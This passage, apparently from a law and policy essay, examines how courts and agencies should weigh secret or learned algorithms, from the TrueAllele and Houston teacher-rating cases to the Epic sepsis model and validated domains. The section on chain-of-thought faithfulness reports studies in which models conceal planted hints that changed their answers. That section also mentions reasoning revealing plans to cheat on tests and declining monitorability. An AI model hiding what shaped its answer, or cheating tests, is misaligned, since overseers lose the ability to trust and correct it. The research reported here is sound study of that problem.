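A federal court in Texas was less willing to tolerate secrecy in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district rated teachers by comparing their pupils' improvement on tests with a statistical model's prediction, and a teacher could lose their job over a low rating. SAS, a software company, calculated the ratings and treated its method as a trade secret. Teachers received general information about the method with their ratings, but their expert said that nobody could check or reproduce a rating without SAS's equations, code and assumptions.

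The district conceded that it would not promptly correct a teacher's rating even if someone found a mistake. Because the model compared teachers with each other, correcting one rating meant paying to rerun the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's ratings. A validation study would not have helped a teacher whose pupils' results had gone into the wrong file.

The judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial. He rejected their separate claim that the ratings were so irrational that they were unconstitutional, since a policy can be rational even if its measurements are rough. He also suggested that if a secret method can't support fair dismissals, a court can strike down the dismissal policy and leave the company's trade secrets protected. Although no court ever found the ratings inaccurate, the district settled later that year and agreed not to end teachers' contracts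 based on ratings the teachers couldn't verify.

The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they look, because Loomis could check his answers and the judge had reasons for the sentence that didn't depend on COMPAS. The teachers could check almost nothing, and a rating could end a teacher's career largely by itself.

### Source code for DNA software

Courts have split more sharply over TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA mixtures too small or too complicated for the usual laboratory methods. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by the probability of the same data if an unrelated person did instead.

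In 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along his route. The swabs from the revolver were unsuitable for ordinary DNA analysis, but the DNA-analysis program TrueAllele linked him to the gun. His lawyers asked for the program's source code. Forensic's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that the trial judge refused, as courts in other states had done.

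In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division reversed the lower court and ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code under a protective order, along with records of its testing, design, bugs and changes. A defendant has to show a particular need for this material, and the court held that Pickett had done so. According to Criminal Legal News, the penalties the court suggested for leaks included license suspension and criminal contempt. The ruling did not decide whether a jury would hear TrueAllele's results, so their weight was not yet settled.

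New York's highest court reached the opposite conclusion in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). A jury had convicted John Wakefield of murder after hearing TrueAllele's finding that the DNA on several items, including the cord used to strangle the victim, was vastly more probable if it was his than if it came from an unrelated person. His lawyers never got the source code, but they were able to cross-examine Mark Perlin, who developed the program. The court let the results keep their full weight as evidence. It held that scientists generally accepted TrueAllele's method, that validation studies supported this, and that the prosecution didn't need to disclose the code to prove general acceptance.

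Courts in both states ask whether the relevant scientists generally accept a method. The New Jersey judges counted computer scientists as relevant and asked whether TrueAllele's code correctly carries out its method. They relied on a 2016 report by the president's science advisers, which treated the soundness of a method and the correctness of its software as separate questions.

Validation studies test both at once, but only on the samples in the study. The computer scientists Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews told the New Jersey court that correct results on those samples don't rule out errors on samples of other kinds. Software can fail on one input and work on every input close to it, whereas a bridge that holds ten tons will also hold nine. If a bug gave a wrong result for one sample in 2,000, a study of 200 samples would have about a 90% chance of missing it, and a laboratory that analyzed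 10,000 samples would get about five of them wrong.

Reviewers had already found errors in other DNA programs by reading their code. Heimdahl and Matthews reported at least 13 coding faults in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele. One fault affected 60 criminal cases and led to new likelihood ratios in 24 of them, though this doesn't show whether any verdict would have changed. Reviewers also found an undisclosed function in a program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. The function tended to overstate the evidence of guilt.

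The prosecution had 36 validation studies of TrueAllele, but according to Heimdahl and Matthews, people from its developer or from law enforcement agencies had taken part in 35 of them. That doesn't make the studies wrong, but it is a good reason to allow an independent review. The New Jersey judges were also unimpressed by the number of courts that had admitted TrueAllele. They called this precedent a "house of cards" because many of those courts had repeated an early Pennsylvania ruling that scientists can validate a program without its code.

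New Jersey has the better argument on disclosure, because disclosing the code under a protective order would do the vendor little harm, and a bug could send an innocent person to prison. But Wakefield is right that the code isn't enough, because only tests on samples from known people can show how well the mathematical model describes real mixtures of DNA.

### Explanations in France and the European Union

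France's Constitutional Council addressed learned models in June 2018, when it reviewed a new data-protection law that let agencies make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The Council upheld the law because an agency had to tell people that it had used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. If secrecy prevented that explanation, the agency couldn't base a decision on the algorithm alone.

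The Council added that the agency must understand the program well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it applied to them. An agency therefore can't rely solely on a system that revises its own rules without the agency's control and approval, though an official who makes the decision can still consider the system's output. A model whose weights stay fixed after training doesn't revise its own rules, but the agency might still be unable to explain it in enough detail, and under the French rule no amount of testing would make up for that.

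The EU's Court of Justice considered explanations of automated assessments in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and said that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The score indicated that her credit was very good, so the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her did not explain the refusal.

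The court held that the GDPR gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a formula nor a description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data about them would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrets must show them to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against disclosing trade secrets to people in her position was therefore invalid.

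The court did not address how much weight the score deserved, and according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Austrian court must decide the dispute itself. CK won only an explanation of the score, more than five years after an Austrian court first found that Dun & Bradstreet had told her too little. But the ruling adds to SCHUFA, which treated the score itself as a decision, by specifying what the scoring company must tell people.

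The court's suggestion about different data works even for a model nobody can explain. Mrs Reed's agency can change one answer on her form, from getting out of bed unaided to needing help, and run the program again. If it now gives 33 hours, she and the judge know the mistake lost her eight hours a week. The rerun doesn't show whether eight hours is the right amount for that need, so the judge would also want the agency's tests.

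An expert in CK's case had wanted the company to disclose more, including its formula and a list of the scores it gave other people in the six months before and after hers. CK could have used that list to check whether the company used the method it described. The EU court left such checks largely to regulators and national courts. That is reasonable when the checks involve other people's data, but CK has to trust those bodies to carry them out.

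### Deeks's case for letting courts decide

Rulings like these have produced a different standard in almost every court. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thinks this variety can be useful. In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she argues that judges should help work out, case by case, what explanations the law requires. A defendant facing prison needs a different explanation from a court reviewing a national regulation. Judges see these differences in actual disputes and can adjust as the technology improves, while a statute might lock in one kind of explanation. If courts demand explanations, developers will also have a reason to build systems that provide them.

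Deeks doesn't expect judges to demand the model's inner workings every time. Some methods explain a model without opening it, by changing the inputs and observing the output. These may be all a litigant needs, and they reveal less of what the vendor keeps secret.

The weakness of Deeks's proposal is that courts shape requirements only in the cases that reach them. Defendants who plead guilty and claimants who can't find a lawyer never ask for an explanation. When somebody does ask, the court may demand very little. The Wisconsin Supreme Court required a page of warnings, which gave Northpointe hardly any reason to explain COMPAS better. Courts can still do what Deeks proposes, but they would do it better if legislation set a minimum level of disclosure.

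### Whether a language model's reasons are its reasons

An agency can ask a language model for its reasons, and many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Under *Chenery*, however, an agency must defend a decision on the grounds it actually used, so these explanations are useful only if they reflect how the model reached its answer.

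Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a line added, such as a claim that an expert favors answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether its reasoning cites the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cited such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

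Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers. A model's size affected this rate less than its family and training did. An agency therefore can't assume that a bigger model will report its reasons more reliably.

The gap between the reasoning and the final answer matters more for a court. Using a keyword count, Young found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their answers. A caseworker who pastes the answer into Mrs Reed's file would usually leave out that acknowledgment. Agencies should keep the reasoning as well, though some vendors show customers only a summary of it.

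These percentages are rough. In earlier work on the same 10,276 responses, Young found that three ways of classifying them gave overall rates almost 13 percentage points apart. Researchers also disagree about what the percentages measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model can mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. Its experiments used fairly small models, but the point is sound. A person who takes an expert's tip and then finds a good argument for it may honestly report only the argument.

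That defense is stronger for the model than for an agency. Suppose a supervisor's note in the file says the budget allows about 25 hours, and a model then recommends 25 and explains that Mrs Reed can get out of bed unaided. That explanation might be accurate but incomplete. If the note changed the figure and the law forbids considering the budget, the judge needed to know that the note had affected the recommendation.

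The agency can test whether the note mattered without trusting the model's account. Because a language model's answers vary, it can run the file 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the typical recommendation rises from 25 hours to 32 when the note is removed, the note affected the recommendation, whatever the model wrote. An influence that nobody thought to test for could still go unnoticed.

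Even incomplete reasoning can help an overseer notice something wrong, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Researchers call this monitorability. In September 2026 OpenAI said monitorability had decreased in its newest model. A developer has little reason to invent such a finding about its own product, so overseers should take it seriously. The decrease also means an agency can't rely on a good result from last year's model when it switches to a new one.

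### An error rate and one person's case

Testing shows how often a system errs, but a litigant needs to know whether it erred in her case. Suppose Mrs Reed's program decides 20,000 claims and gets 5% wrong. A judge can learn from a good audit that about 1,000 people have the wrong hours, but not whether Mrs Reed is one of them.

| | Claims | Wrong hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form contains a serious mistake | 600 | 540 | 90% |
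| Form is correct | 19,400 | 460 | 2.4% |
| All | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% |

Before the hearing, a fair estimate of the chance that her figure is wrong is 5%. If her doctor persuades the judge that she can't get out of bed alone, the chance rises to 90%. The program's good overall record then no longer helps the agency, and the judge needs only her form and her doctor's evidence to see this. The agency can correct the form and rerun the program, and the judge can then give the new figure as much weight as the tests support.

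Nobody can look up whose DNA was on the revolver, so Mr Pickett's lawyers have to check the result in other ways. They can read the code, and they can also ask another laboratory to analyze the same data with a different program. Two programs were used in a New York murder case in 2016. STRmix's result implicated the defendant, Oral Hillary, while TrueAllele's was inconclusive. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not validated the program for its own use, and later acquitted him. Agreement between the two programs would have provided some reassurance, although they might both rely on the same mistaken assumption.

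Where no such check is possible, the court can rely only on the error rate from testing. A 5% error rate may be good enough for a first estimate of somebody's care hours if she can appeal, but it would be far too high if the system's output were the only evidence in a murder trial.

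## How far a system's expertise extends beyond its tested task

An error rate describes the cases tested and may not hold for claimants unlike them. Suppose an agency tested its program on frail claimants over 65 and found it more accurate than every nurse in the state. Another claimant, Mrs Reed, is 42 and has multiple sclerosis, which is much worse on some days than on others. The test gives a judge good reason to defer to the program about an 80-year-old with a weak heart, but very little reason to defer to it about Mrs Reed.

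A narrow task strengthens the case for deference because testers can count the system's mistakes, but it also limits that case because a program's skill may not carry over even to a task that looks the same. A nurse's skill, however, usually carries over a little. For example, a nurse who is good at assessing 80-year-olds will probably think to ask a younger woman about her bad days.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes software that looked for hip fractures on X-rays. Given a patient with a fracture and one without, it scored the patient with the fracture higher 78% of the time. The figure fell to 52%, barely better than chance, when researchers compared patients who were alike in age, weight, pain and similar respects, and whose X-rays were taken with the same priority on the same type of scanner. Much of the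 software's apparent skill had come from clues such as the scanner, which would not help in a hospital that had only one.

An overseer who follows Lange's rule does not defer to a system on questions outside its validated domain, so the overseer has to work out where that domain ends.

### How a case falls outside the validated domain

A system may be used on different people from those it was tested on. In the invented audit of Mrs Reed's program, most of the errors were among claimants who lived alone. A state where most claimants live with relatives could test the program honestly, get an excellent result and then sell the program to a state where most claimants live alone and the error rate could be higher.

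Conditions can also change after the test. EuroSCORE predicts how likely patients are to die in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report that at the start of a ten-year study in Britain and Ireland, it predicted that 5.6% would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. It still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, so a surgeon could use it to decide whom to watch most closely, but not to tell a patient her chances. A benefits program that sets hours also needs accurate numbers, not just an accurate ranking.

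Agencies sometimes use a tool for a task it wasn't tested on. Suppose an agency tested a score for deciding which claimants a nurse should visit first, and then, after a budget cut, used it to set their hours of care. A mistake that used to make a claimant wait a week for a visit now reduces her care, and the agency has tested only how well the score orders visits.

Finally, the question may include a value judgment. A program can predict how many claimants will fall if the agency cuts everyone's care by two hours. No test can show that it is right about how many falls are acceptable to save $2 million, because nobody has a set of correct answers to compare it with. These judgments are easy to miss when a programmer has turned them into a cut-off score.

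### When fraud is common and when it is rare

A tool's results can also deserve different weight in two settings even if the tool works equally well in both. Suppose a screening tool catches 90% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. One agency uses it only on claims from clinics already under suspicion, where 20% of claims are fraudulent. Another uses it on all claims, of which 1% are fraudulent.

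| For every 10,000 claims | 20% fraudulent | 1% fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 1,800 of 2,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Honest claims flagged | 400 of 8,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Flags that are correct | 82% | 15% |
| Unflagged claims that are honest | 97.4% | 99.9% |
| All claims classified correctly | 94% | 95% |

The vendor could truthfully say that the tool is slightly more accurate at the second agency, where 85% of its flags are wrong.

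A fraudulent claim is 18 times as likely as an honest one to be flagged (90% ÷ 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 18. At the first agency, odds of 1 to 4 become 18 to 4, and at the second, odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99. For a flag alone to make fraud more likely than not, more than 1 in 19 of an agency's claims (about 5.3%) must be fraudulent.

At the first agency, a flag might justify holding a payment while somebody investigates, but at the second it justifies no more than a look at the file. A claim that passes the screen deserves slightly more trust at the second agency, though, because fraud is rarer there. Agencies often don't know how common fraud is among their claims, but they can find out by investigating a random sample.

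### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who didn't 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. Of the 2,552 patients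 with sepsis, it caught only 183 whose doctors had been slow to give antibiotics, the cases where an alert is most useful.

The main reason seems to be that Epic had tested a different task. It counted a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and dated the onset from when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognized, at about the time they recognized it. The Michigan researchers ignored scores that came after a doctor had acted. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed their study. One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, conceded that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own definition of sepsis. But hospitals buy a warning system to detect sepsis that their doctors have not yet noticed.

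Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems, and the new one did better at all four. To compare the sites, they set each alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

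| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who developed sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Right patient scored higher | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Score that triggered an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, in Cleveland, but its alerts were more often correct in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The fraud example showed the same effect. The alert threshold also differed between sites, so a score of 20 would have raised an alert in Michigan but not at the other three sites.

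A tool's error rates may change when the population changes, though the fraud example assumed they stay the same. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version in Boston without training it on local patients. Alerts were right 14% of the time for patients over 69 and 23% of the time for those under 34, even though sepsis was ten times as common in the older group. If the error rates had been the same for both groups, alerts would have been right more often for the older patients. But the model wrongly flagged about 32% of older patients without sepsis and under 1% of younger ones. A reviewer therefore needs results measured in the group in question, and can't safely calculate them from the overall figures.

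Easy cases can also improve a system's overall result. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, studied nearly 200,000 visits to another group of Massachusetts hospitals. When comparing a patient who had sepsis with one who didn't, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 89% of the time overall, but only 75% of the time among patients admitted from the emergency department. Most of the other visits were by people who went home the same day, hardly any of whom had sepsis. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 under one official definition to 5,832 under another.

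As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organizations still used Epic's first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the new version on its own patients. Van Calster and colleagues go further and argue that a prediction model can never be called validated, because patients and measurements keep changing. They also recommend testing models in many places and monitoring them afterward, so a more useful reading is that "validated" means little unless it comes with where, when and on whom the model was tested. Taken literally, their argument would mean that a judge could never defer to a prediction model.

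### Chatbots and policy questions

People can count a sepsis model's errors. In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* (2026), Coglianese argues that this is the crucial difference between tools that agencies can validate for a defined task and chatbots that officials consult on policy. He thinks an agency may rely on a well-tested tool for specific, repeatable tasks because it can compare the tool's results with real outcomes or human decisions.

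His example of the other kind is the national limit on ozone in the air, which is 70 parts per billion. He asked ChatGPT whether the Environmental Protection Agency should tighten it, and it confidently recommended 60 and gave plausible reasons. He compares such answers to the opinions of an overconfident taxi driver. The agency sets basically one national standard per pollutant, so nobody can calculate how often ChatGPT gets such standards right. To defend a limit of 60 in court, the agency would have to study the health evidence and compare the alternatives itself, as it does now, and ChatGPT's answer would add nothing to that analysis.

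Coglianese also describes how DOGE staff used a language model to look for contracts to cancel at the Veterans Administration. They asked it which contracts were not "directly supporting patient care", and it apparently picked out some that supplied critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow its output.

The VA example doesn't quite fit the contrast, because DOGE asked the same question about many contracts. Hospital managers could have labeled 200 of them by hand, and DOGE could have counted how often the model agreed. So an agency can validate a chatbot for a defined task, and it can also misuse a narrow tool on a policy question. The important condition is that somebody can check the answer. Nobody could check the answers about the humanities grants, because Fox never defined DEI.

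Many policy questions combine value judgments with forecasts, which are easier to check. An agency could use a model to forecast how many asthma attacks a lower ozone limit would prevent, and test the model by comparing its forecasts about past limits with what happened. Deciding how much industry should pay to prevent each attack is a value judgment. A court could give the tested model's forecast some weight and still expect the agency to explain that judgment.

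Coglianese adds that an agency that deliberately refused to use a tool proven better than its staff would almost certainly be acting arbitrarily. That seems too strong, because the agency might have tested the tool on only some of its cases, or its statute might require an official to decide. A later version of the essay, *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence* in The Regulatory Review, extends the warning about chatbots to AI agents.

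### Whether broader models solve the problem

Epic's model can only predict sepsis, but a recent language model can draft a contract, fix a program and discuss multiple sclerosis. If Mrs Reed mentions that her sister used to cook for her, a language model can take that into account even though the form has no box for it. This is a real advantage over the narrow program. One could reasonably argue that a system this broad has no point beyond which its competence suddenly ends.

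However, broad models have proved uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains why an average can hide this. Imagine a bridge that alternates between 2-meter spans, which are safe, and 8-meter spans, which sag. The pylons stand for things the model knows, and the spans for questions where it must fill in the gap. The average span is 5 meters, but long spans make up 80% of the distance, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 meters (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 meters, which makes the whole bridge safer, but 80% of the distance is still on the weaker spans.

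This theoretical model assumes that developers add pylons evenly. They could make the bridge more even by putting new pylons in the longest gaps first, but they would have to know where those gaps are. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports that the unevenness in a large system is still easy to observe but hard to explain.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured unevenness more directly. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research tasks and simulated customer-service tasks, running each task five times. Newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable. The models often succeeded at a task on one run and failed at it on another. Most coped well when a tool they were using broke down, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions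 without changing the meaning.

Random failures cause a different problem from narrow expertise. If a program is always wrong about people who live alone, a tester can discover this and send those people to a nurse. A tester can't do the same for a model that has a one-in-five chance of being wrong about any claimant, but running the model several times and taking the majority answer can help. If five independent runs are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But runs of the same model are unlikely to be fully independent, and repetition doesn't help with questions the model always gets wrong.

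Rabanser and colleagues also asked whether the models' confidence was informative. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that when they gave answers an 80% chance of being correct, closer to 80% of those answers were correct. But a model that gave every answer an 80% chance and got 80% of them right would be perfectly calibrated, and its confidence would not help anyone choose which answers to check. The models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved on the customer-service tasks but not noticeably on the research tasks. These results come from two sets of tasks, and developers have since released stronger models.

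A model's reliability can also depend heavily on the length of the task. The LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% reliability in METR's tests, which mostly involve software. In another LessWrong discussion, *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a commenter wrote in April 2026 that the best public models had a time horizon of a little over an hour at 80% reliability. The commenter warned that both measures had become less informative as models improved. Still, the 12-hour figure is a very misleading guide to what the model can do dependably.

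A court would usually want a success rate above 80%. On these rough figures, making a task 12 times shorter raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, which quadruples the odds of success. If the pattern continued, making it 12 times shorter again, or about five minutes long, would quadruple the odds again and raise the success rate to 94%. This is only an extrapolation for the kinds of tasks METR uses, and it doesn't show how well a model would set hours of home care.

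Broad competence is a good reason to try a model on a new task, and perhaps to expect it to need less testing before it is useful, but it doesn't replace testing the model on that task.

### Questions a reviewer can ask

A judge or auditor can usually tell whether a case lies within the validated domain without any technical skill, if the agency kept records of its tests:

- Who was in the test, where and when, and how many of them were like this person?
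- Who decided what the right answers were, and how?
- Did the test measure the decision the agency is making now, or only something related to it?
- How common is the thing the system looks for among the agency's cases, and how many of its flags were correct?
- What has changed since the test, including the software, the form and the law?
- Could anyone check the answer, or does it depend partly on what the agency ought to value?
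- If the system is a language model, does the answer stay the same when somebody runs it again or rewords the question?

The answers will sometimes be a matter of degree. Suppose 15 of the claimants in the agency's test were under 50, and the program got all of them right. That is some evidence that the program is reliable for people Mrs Reed's age, but by the rule of thumb about clean samples, its error rate for them could still be as high as 20%. The judge might give the figure a little weight and pay much more attention to her doctor. If none of the 15 had an illness that varies from day to day, the judge should give the figure even less weight.

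Human experts also have, in effect, a validated domain. A heart surgeon may know no more about home care than the judge does, and Coglianese mentions colleagues with advanced degrees who answer hard questions far outside their fields with complete confidence. But experts can often recognize when they have reached the limit of their expertise and say so. A nurse who has never assessed anyone with multiple sclerosis can admit it, call a colleague who has, and write in the file that she isn't sure. If she doesn't, a lawyer can ask her in court how many such patients she has seen. Mrs Reed's program gives a figure of 25 hours, but its output doesn't show whether it has processed many forms like hers or none.

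Designers can build in some of this caution. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the new sepsis model's scores during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because early scores are too erratic. This advice is honest, but about 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients became ill in that first hour and never had a usable score. If a benefits agency had kept enough nurses, it could likewise have its program decline to assess any form unlike those it was tested on and send the claimant to a nurse.
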